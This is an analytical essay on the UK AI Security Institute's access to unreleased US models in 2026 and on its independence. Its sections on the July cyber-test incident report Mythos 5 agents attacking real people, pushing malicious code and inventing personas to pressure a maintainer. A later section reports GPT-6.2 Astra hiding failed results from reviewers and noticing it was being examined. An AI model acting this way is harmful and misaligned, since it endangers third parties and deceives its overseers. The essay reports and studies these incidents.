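The June 2026 executive order put the US government's own tests ahead of access for "trusted partners", and it left open whether an allied government could be one. On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first sharing it with the UK institute. News outlets then reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until American officials had tested them. The White House reportedly withdrew the request in October. Neither company cited distrust of the institute as a reason for holding anything back, and most of the evidence suggests that the US government was responsible.

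### April: the test of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos models, on 7 April and gave it only to selected organisations. According to PoliticsHome, the British government was the only one besides the US government known to have direct access. The UK institute published the only independent assessment of the model.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

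The second was the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that the institutes later gave Kimi K3. The UK institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a separate simulated attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office network, so the failure shows little about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

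The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside the network. It also expected better scores if the model could process more text per attempt. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May the institute tested a newer version, which finished the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. The institute was therefore getting updates as well as the launch version.

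### Early September: Anthropic withholds a model and OpenAI shares one

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 together with Fable 5.1. They share an underlying model, but Mythos lets vetted researchers do sensitive work in cyber security and biology that Fable blocks. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that the company was coordinating with the US government to add more partners in the US and abroad, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

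About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the UK institute had not received the model before its release, although comparable American organisations had. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the FT called this the first time anyone had kept a major model from the institute before launch. That claim is too broad, because Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it in March 2025. This may well have been the first time Anthropic had done so with a major model. It had skipped new government tests for Opus 4.1, but that was a small update.

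Anthropic did not explain its decision. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that his staff lacked access to the model.

The institute could presumably still use Fable 5.1 like any customer. It lost access to the less restricted version, which would show what an attacker could do after breaking Fable's filters. It also lost the chance to test the model before launch. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that a developer can still change its safeguards at that stage.

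Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, and cautioned that the test does not predict real behaviour. The UK institute had independently tested Mythos 5 but could not check whether Mythos 5.1 was better, so the public also lost a second opinion.

OpenAI released its most advanced model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, after the UK institute had tested it. OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability as "critical". That same week, Anthropic withheld a model with dangerous cyber abilities from the institute.

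### 24 September: the request becomes public

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. According to Reuters, Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

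The senior official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. It also wanted to go first "because they're American companies", and the official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

Neither company commented. Politico reported that they had not objected, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Some later accounts call the request an order or a ban, but nobody has cited a legal power behind it. Both companies had seen the Commerce Department remove Anthropic's models from the market in June, so they had good reason to take a White House request seriously.

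Politico's report did not make clear which models the request covered. On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took the request to cover these three, but neither company confirmed it. If he is right, the models had already been public for two days when the story appeared. The institute would have lost its chance to test them early, and perhaps access to versions with reduced safeguards, but it could still have used the public versions.

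### 11 October: the reported reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had changed its mind and that the institute would again get unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). British AI minister Kanishka Narayan had lobbied behind the scenes, according to the report. Google's inclusion is puzzling because Politico had named only the other two companies. The request may have been wider than Politico knew, or the Telegraph may have listed the institute's main suppliers.

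Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan said publicly the next day that the institute would keep its access to models before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). No government or company has published the terms, so it is unclear whether the UK institute may now test at the same time as the Americans or must still wait for them to finish, and whether the change covers Mythos 5.1.

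The length of the interruption is unknown because nobody has said when ONCD made its request or exactly when it withdrew it. The two newspaper reports are 17 days apart, but by 11 October the institute had been without Mythos 5.1 for 40 days.

| Model | Release | What the UK institute received |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April, selected organisations | Access in April, and a newer version by mid-May |
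| Mythos 5 | June, then selected US organisations | Access by July; exact date not public |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, selected US organisations | Nothing before release, and no later handover announced |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September, public | Access before release |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September, public | Probably nothing before release; the public products afterwards |

It is unclear whether access has held since the reversal. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of posts whose newest entries are from 26 October, includes no pre-release test of an American model launched after the reversal. Anthropic's summary for Haiku 5.5, released in October, mentions no such test either. But the institute often publishes late or not at all. Its findings on Astra came out on 28 September, more than three weeks after the launch. The evidence that access resumed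 is the Telegraph's report and Narayan's assurance, neither of which identifies a model the institute has received since.

### Was it policy for "every new frontier model"?

The senior official's claim is wrong if it covers the years before summer 2026. The two institutes tested models jointly in 2024, and both tested Opus 4.5 before its release in November 2025. In June 2026 ONCD and the White House's science office asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. So any such policy was about three months old when the official called it standard.

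Officials do not seem to have applied it consistently even within those three months. The UK institute was testing Mythos 5 by July, although Anthropic had limited the model to selected American organisations. In September the institute tested Astra before the public could use it.

The official might reply that the policy only requires Americans to test a model first, and that they had finished testing Astra when OpenAI gave it to the British. That is possible, since nobody has published the dates of the American tests. But it makes the treatment of Mythos 5.1 harder to explain. Anthropic had already released that model to American organisations, and under the June order the government reviews a model before its release to partners. If American testing was the only condition, the UK institute should have been able to get Mythos 5.1 by 1 September.

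The official's other reason, securing American systems, fits Mythos 5.1 better, since American defenders could use the model to find and fix their own flaws before foreigners had it. But it does not fit Astra, which OpenAI released to everyone on 3 September despite rating its hacking ability as critical. Neither reason explains both cases. The official was probably describing a new and unsettled practice as if it were an established rule.

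### Why Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1

American pressure is the most likely explanation, although the evidence is indirect. Anthropic's announcement tied foreign access to coordination with the US government, and the company had seen in June what could happen when officials objected to foreigners using its models. The Financial Times reported that British officials saw the decision as part of a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies, which were aligning themselves with the administration.

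As Ticong points out, Mythos 5 was also restricted to American organisations, yet the UK institute still got it. One difference is that Mythos 5.1 was the first new Mythos model since the White House finished its framework for classified tests on 3 August, so Anthropic may have faced new terms. But OpenAI released Astra under the same framework, and no outsider has seen what the framework requires for allied testers.

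Later accounts by Butcher and Kommersant say more definitely that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5.1 because of the White House's request. That could be true only if ONCD made the request at least three weeks before Politico reported it. But Kommersant dates the American decision to late September, too late to have affected a release on 1 September.

**Anthropic's own caution** could also have played a part. In July, agents running on Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people during one of the institute's cyber tests. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. A company might reasonably wait for a tester to repair its defences before giving it a stronger model. On 1 October, the institute said it still had security work to do.

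A less generous version of this theory is that Anthropic was punishing the institute for publishing what happened. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that the company has not linked its decision to the July findings. The relationship also seems to have survived. In October the institute published its own analysis of why Mythos 5 misbehaved, and the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) notes that Anthropic had carried out a separate one. OpenAI still shared Astra, even though its agents had also taken unauthorised actions in the institute's tests. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks, because Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the actions, so OpenAI had less to be embarrassed about.

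**Securing American systems first** makes some sense as a reason to hold back a model that is good at finding software flaws. Giving a British tester access adds another place from which the model could leak, and the July tests showed that agents could reach the outside world. But the institute runs its cyber tests mainly on simulated networks and exists to help developers reduce risks, so keeping Mythos 5.1 from it would have done little to protect American companies from hackers. The reason is even weaker for Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna, if those were the models ONCD meant, because hackers could buy access to them from 22 September.

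**Distrust of Britain** is the least supported explanation. The American lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get earlier access if it were not "the global leader in censorship", a reference to its rules on online speech. Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had promised during a visit to the UN that he would push for common international safety standards.

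But the senior official talked about the companies being American and didn't mention anything Britain had done. The European Union's cyber security agency, ENISA, didn't have Mythos 5.1 either, and had only just begun testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks. The reversal became public the day before Narayan was due to tell AI companies that they could not be left to regulate themselves, which would have been a strange time to drop the request if British regulation had been the reason for it. The two governments may have traded something in private, but nothing in the published accounts suggests it.

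American pressure therefore explains the late September request, which the British government confirmed. It probably also explains why Mythos 5.1 was held back, but Anthropic's caution after July is a serious alternative explanation, and none of the parties has said what happened.

### A trusted tester can still lose access

Neither of the White House's reasons concerned how well the UK institute protects models or how fairly it judges them. A year earlier, Anthropic had given the UK institute unprotected models and lists of known weaknesses. The company could have withheld Mythos 5.1 because the US government regarded it as a security asset, while still believing that the British testers were careful and fair.

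This changes what outsiders can infer from the institute's access to models. In June a minister attributed its early access to developers' respect for it. Respect may be necessary under a voluntary system, but after September it was not enough. An American developer must now be both willing to share a model and confident that Washington will not mind. A fall in access could reflect a problem with either, and only unwillingness to share would show that a company had lost trust in the institute.

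Likewise, the reported reversal that let companies share models again does not show that Anthropic or OpenAI trusted the institute more than they did in August. It removed an obstacle that the White House had created.

The companies' silence is harder to interpret. Neither publicly defended the institute, even though it had helped both find and fix weaknesses. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, treated the withholding of Mythos 5.1 as Anthropic's own choice, and Anthropic's silence makes that interpretation more plausible. But complaining publicly would have meant opposing the government that had suspended Anthropic's sales three months earlier, and the institute's help probably didn't matter enough to either company to justify that.

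### Relying on American goodwill

The British government avoided a public quarrel. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates government business, said the institute still worked closely with its partners, "including Anthropic", and pointed to the test of Astra. Its spokesperson argued that the risks cross borders and countries have to deal with them together, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The statement did not explain why the institute lacked Mythos 5.1. If the Telegraph's account is right, Narayan's private lobbying seems to have achieved more than a protest would have.

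The Next Web wrote in early September that withholding Mythos 5.1 might be a one-time decision, and that Anthropic's next frontier model would show whether it was. If Anthropic withheld that model too and OpenAI followed its example, Britain would lose the access the institute's work depends on. Less than two weeks after the Financial Times report, Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, apparently without letting the institute test it first. OpenAI apparently did the same with Sol and Luna, and for a few weeks Britain seemed to have lost that access.

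Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a think tank, had expected this. He called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come" and said any British AI strategy that relied on the UK AI institute beyond the next two years was "unserious". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

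The reversal counts against the most pessimistic version of McBride's forecast, since Britain got its access back within weeks by asking for it. But it does not answer his main argument, because the White House had shown that it could interrupt the institute's work without a law or a published decision, and nothing prevents it from doing so again. Another interruption would stop the institute's early tests of the most capable models, but not its tests of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download.

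Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was more worried about safety than about British strategy. He called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that the UK institute had more overall capacity than CAISI, which the two institutes' budgets support. If American officials test first and the British test late or never, fewer people with the right skills examine a model while its developer can still fix it. The NSA makes up for some of that in cyber security, but the classified tests do not cover biology or loss of control.

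Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, blamed the voluntary system. He said an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and called for compulsory independent testing. A legal duty would help against a company that preferred not to be tested, but it would have been much less use in September, because Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations and a British law on products sold in Britain would not have reached it. If Britain required a company to share a model and the US demanded that the company withhold it, the company would probably obey the US, which can stop it from exporting, or keep the model out of Britain.

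Newton-Rex's proposal would put more pressure on developers over models they want to sell in Britain, such as Opus 5.5, because they would have a commercial reason to ask the White House for permission to share them with the UK institute. But it would also give critics such as Byrne a better example of Britain trying to regulate American technology.

The institute's best protection against being shut out may be its usefulness to the Americans. In May its testers broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and got hacking tips from it, The Star reports. The institute tells companies about the problems it finds so they can fix them. A White House that wants American models and systems to be secure loses that help when it shuts the testers out. This may have helped Narayan's case, but no public account explains why the administration changed its mind.

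### Did the security remit matter?

Some observers had seen the change of name in February 2025 as an attempt to please Trump. If that was its purpose, it had achieved little by September 2026, when the White House made the institute wait for new models because the companies were American. The security remit did not protect the institute, since an AI Safety Institute would have had to wait for the same reason.

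The remit may have helped the institute get access in the first place. Its cyber tests gave Anthropic a reason to share Mythos Preview in April, and it could draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, its partner in publishing advice for defenders. But the institute had tracked AI's hacking abilities since 2023, so it did not need a new name to do this work.

The UK institute's remit may also have hurt its access. An institute that concentrates on hacking and weapons will ask for the models that Washington guards most closely, often with their safeguards reduced. A tester that studied bias could have done most of its work on Fable 5.1. American officials might also be slower to share a hacking tool with an institute that has close ties to another country's intelligence services, even an ally's. But no official has given this as a reason, and the UK institute had received Mythos Preview and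 Mythos 5 despite those ties.

The institute's remit therefore had little effect on whether it had to wait, though it may have made the delay more harmful. The institute most needs early access to new American models for its work on cyber security, which is also the subject where the White House has been most willing to interfere.

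## 2026: the UK institute publishes findings against the companies that supply it

An institute that depends on companies for unreleased models has a reason to be lenient with them. In August 2026 the UK institute named Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a public report on AI agents that had acted against real people during one of its cyber tests. The report also covered serious mistakes the institute itself had made in the test. Its publications that autumn are in some ways better evidence of how free it is to criticise these companies.

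### The July tests

The institute was comparing two simulated networks, one established and one new. Agents had to solve a hacking challenge on them, such as finding a protected piece of data. Staff ran the challenge 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. As usual in its cyber tests, the institute gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, to see the most each model could do.

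The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in ten of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five unnamed models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in about one run in five. That rate is a poor guide to how it would behave elsewhere, because most of these actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and later agents reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left for them.

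In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The institute acknowledged its own mistakes. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs it had set up the task wrongly, so that the agent believed there was no solution within the rules. Nobody was watching the runs live, and general security monitoring raised the alarm only on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned behaviour. Staff then stopped everything within an hour. But in other runs the agent could have solved the task within the rules and broke them anyway, so the mistakes do not fully explain the behaviour.

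### Who knew beforehand, and what the companies said

Before publishing, the institute told GitHub, the platform where much of this happened. It had briefed the National Cyber Security Centre on the day it discovered the problem, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. The institute said it was investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI, but did not say in its public post whether either company had read a draft. Letting a developer remove findings would do a lot of harm to the institute's independence, though letting it correct factual errors would do little.

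The institute included a caveat that was generous to the companies, writing that the models, as configured for the test, are not commercially available. But iTnews notes that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5, without the filters it builds into Fable 5, to invited organisations for defensive work. The test was therefore closer to some real use than the caveat suggests, although invited defenders are not ordinary customers.

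Both companies drew attention to the test's design in their first statements. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, OpenAI said the test took place under "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use", and Anthropic called for "stronger, shared standards" for building and securing test environments. Neither company disputed the findings in the statements quoted.

Anthropic was blunter about its own model in October. The company called the behaviour severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026). Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on 23 October, alongside a second study by the institute. Anthropic and the institute evidently coordinated the timing, which raises the question of whether they also coordinated their conclusions.

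XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the UK institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could recognise tests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, since customers would pay for a better-behaved model but not for one that behaves well only when tested.

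The institute's study also weakened the excuse that Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the situation was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other providers' models, though the problem was particularly marked in Mythos 5. They advised evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that the situation is simulated.

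### A choice or a necessity?

The August report is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because the institute would have found it difficult to stay silent. The agents had acted in public, outsiders had seen the malicious code, and OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their own incidents in late July. The institute also stood to gain from criticising the models, since the worse they looked, the less blame would fall on the testers.

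Readers criticised the institute over the episode. Willison (2026), a software blogger, described it as the institute accidentally attacking others during a test. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thought talk of AI "going rogue" hid the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, agreed with Martin about monitoring but called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" and approved of the disclosure.

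The institute has since scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed. It also planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit evaluator. METR is a sensible choice, but it works with the same developers and so may have some of the same reasons to soften its criticism.

The institute had much more freedom about what it published on 28 September. In a post listed among its updates, it reported that OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks on software projects in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. No outsider had seen these attacks, and no one needed a warning. The institute published this unflattering comparison even though OpenAI had given it Astra before releasing the model that month.

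### Access after the criticism

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute four weeks after the August report. Pressure from the White House is a more likely cause than retaliation, which the timing alone cannot establish.

OpenAI's conduct after the September post is more informative, because the institute had already criticised the company twice. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) describes the institute's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. The model hid failed results from reviewers, and in 85% of runs it suspected it was being examined. When it reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see a model's chain of thought.

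GPT-6.2 Astra appears to be the first new American model that the institute is publicly known to have tested since the White House dropped its request. It is unclear from Faisal's account whether OpenAI supplied the model before release. If it did, the institute had kept its access despite two critical reports. If the institute tested only the public product, the evaluation is little evidence of OpenAI's willingness to share, though it would still show that the institute kept publishing unfavourable findings about a supplier.

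Similar evidence for Anthropic is missing. The company cooperated on the October studies, but those concerned a model the institute already had.

### The best-practice paper

On 12 October the AI Security Institute moved from testing developers' systems towards advising on how to build them. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* sets out the technical practices the institute considers most urgent and how it will work with industry to develop them.

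Writing standards with the companies creates a new problem, because a tester that helped design a safety practice has some reason to be slow to conclude that the practice does not work. But standards written without the people who know how the newest models are made might be useless. Publishing the test results for each practice would reduce the risk, because others could then see whether the institute was judging its own work too leniently.

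### The letter to the Prime Minister

The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), gave a much starker message in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November. They argued that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. As AI systems take over more of the work, people may become less able to monitor them. The directors wrote that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently do what its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current techniques will keep more capable systems safe. They concluded, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

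This warning was about the whole industry and did not single out a company for blame. It also depends partly on figures that the companies reported themselves. To illustrate the trend, Faisal cites, for example, Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. An institute that cannot inspect how developers train their models has little choice but to rely on such figures.

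The 2025 press release that announced the institute's renaming as the AI Security Institute did not mention loss of control. Twenty-one months later, the institute's directors made that risk the main subject of their letter to the head of government.

The day after he received the letter, Burnham read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister. The decision to publish the letter was his, though two sources describe it slightly differently. In the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham says he will make the letter public that afternoon. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says he had asked the institute to publish it.

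That decision is good evidence that the institute can give ministers alarming advice, but much weaker evidence that it could publish advice they disliked. Burnham wanted a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency, and the letter supported his case. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter, so Downing Street was probably preparing the announcement before the letter arrived. He also told the committee that people in the AI companies had said intervention was needed. So the letter was not awkward for the Prime Minister or, apparently, for some of the developers.

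Burnham then gave the institute the job of publishing details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami in December, and he offered its expertise to other countries and to the companies. The Budget had put another £500 million towards cyber defences, testing frontier AI and protecting public services, although the government did not say in its announcement how much of this the institute will get. More money and direct access to the Prime Minister make the institute harder for a developer to ignore, but they also tie its reputation to a diplomatic project that ministers want to succeed.

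### How independent the institutes look

The available opinions come mainly from experts, politicians and commentators, many of whom have a stake in the subject. They show what doubts informed people have, but not how common those doubts are among the public.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri give one of the more favourable assessments. They argue that the UK institute could be an "honest broker" in technical disputes because it belongs to neither of the AI superpowers, the US and China. They are less confident about its independence from developers, whose goodwill they describe as no longer certain. Hobbhahn, who praised the August disclosure, works outside government, but his organisation is part of the British testing industry that grew up around the institute.

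In 2025 the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* linked the new defence partnerships to the military use of frontier AI. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the UK institute as "treading a delicate path" as demands for regulation grow. In a letter published by UK Parliament, the writer was concerned that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken a global lobbying role. Clifford did not run the institute, but its present director has also been the Prime Minister's AI adviser, so moves between Downing Street and industry affect how outsiders see it.

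Parliament has also found the institute hard to reach. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that the committee had asked for a meeting in July and heard nothing definite until that week, when the institute offered a date on which MPs would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," he wrote. The July incident may have taken up the directors' time, but it hardly explains a delay of nearly two months. When Scientific American asked for interviews about the August report, the institute declined and the government did not make its staff available. Publishing embarrassing results without letting its researchers discuss them makes the institute look more like part of government than an independent laboratory.

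Only AI Now's criticism directly concerns the security remit. The other criticisms would apply equally to an AI Safety Institute that relied on companies for models and ministers for funding.

Outsiders have less evidence for judging the US institute. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) criticizes limits in today's testing systems and in how the US governs new risks, which is a concern about capacity rather than bias. The critics who spoke to the Associated Press in November were more worried that the White House would alter or mute findings. Neither concern is easy to check, because CAISI's last full report on an American model dates from 2024. The UK institute has published findings on Mythos 5 and Astra, so its critics can judge whether it was too lenient.

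### Proposals to protect independence

**A statutory footing** would mainly protect an institute from ministers. If Parliament or Congress set its tasks and its director's term, a minister could not change the tasks in a speech or cut the term short within days. But governments usually write the bills, and a list of duties based on today's models could soon be out of date. A statute might also make the UK institute look more like a regulator, which its founders tried to avoid because they wanted companies to talk to it.

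**A power to require access** would reduce the UK institute's dependence on developers. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the companies making the most powerful models, and oliritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that Burnham should now deliver it. After OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face, a letter on UK Parliament's website asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey raised the matter with Burnham in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

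Martin is wary of rushing to legislate after every incident and thinks better monitoring and clearer civil liability may deal with immediate failures in testing. A law could oblige OpenAI to hand over a model, but it could not easily produce the weekly meetings and unfinished prototypes that made the 2025 joint work useful. A company could also reasonably ask why the state should force it to supply an unfiltered model to a tester that had recently let one reach the open internet. The institute would need to show that its new network controls and live monitoring work before such a power would seem fair.

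**A right to publish** would help the institute against both developers and ministers. Liam Byrne raised the need for something like it when he told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. He was apparently referring to METR's November assessment of how AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. With an unlimited right, the institute could publish findings that help a rival or an attacker, and a developer that expected this would share less.

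A narrower right to publish might avoid most of this. The institute could publish its main conclusion on every model without anyone's permission, withhold dangerous details, and say who asked for each omission and why. Publishing would still sometimes reveal a model's existence before its developer wanted the public to know, so a short delay until release would probably be necessary.

Separating the institute from its sponsoring department would address a different source of pressure, the department itself. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the institute's work gives the public "visible proof" of Britain's commitment to responsible AI. A department that publishes research partly to prove that commitment may be less eager to publish findings that make its own policies look bad. Byrne's September letter places the AI minister in both the Cabinet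 Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, although the institute's website still named the old science department in November. If the institute now answers to the business department, it works for ministers whose job includes helping companies grow.

Separating the institute from government would also have drawbacks. Being inside government gives it quick contact with the National Cyber Security Centre, and probably helped its letter reach the Prime Minister and the public within two days. A separate body would need its own secure premises and arrangements for handling secrets. It would also still need funding, and if ministers renewed its budget every year, they would keep much of their influence.

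Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making the institute less reliant on early access. It could support private testing firms, help define what government buyers should demand of them, and research ways to verify what AI developers and agents are doing. The UK's accreditation service would certify the firms. This would give the institute useful work that no developer or foreign government could stop by withholding a model. But the proposal also aims to help British firms win business, which could create the conflict CAISI has faced since 2025, between promoting an industry and judging its products. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching the institute's technical staff.

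Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames recent testing failures at AI companies on faulty environments that long-established cyber security standards could have prevented, and suggests that Congress require companies to report incidents. If such a law also covered government testers, the public would learn about accidents like the one in July without relying on the institute to volunteer the information. The public would still not learn about an ordinary test that a model failed without causing an accident, which is the kind of finding a developer or a minister could most easily keep quiet.
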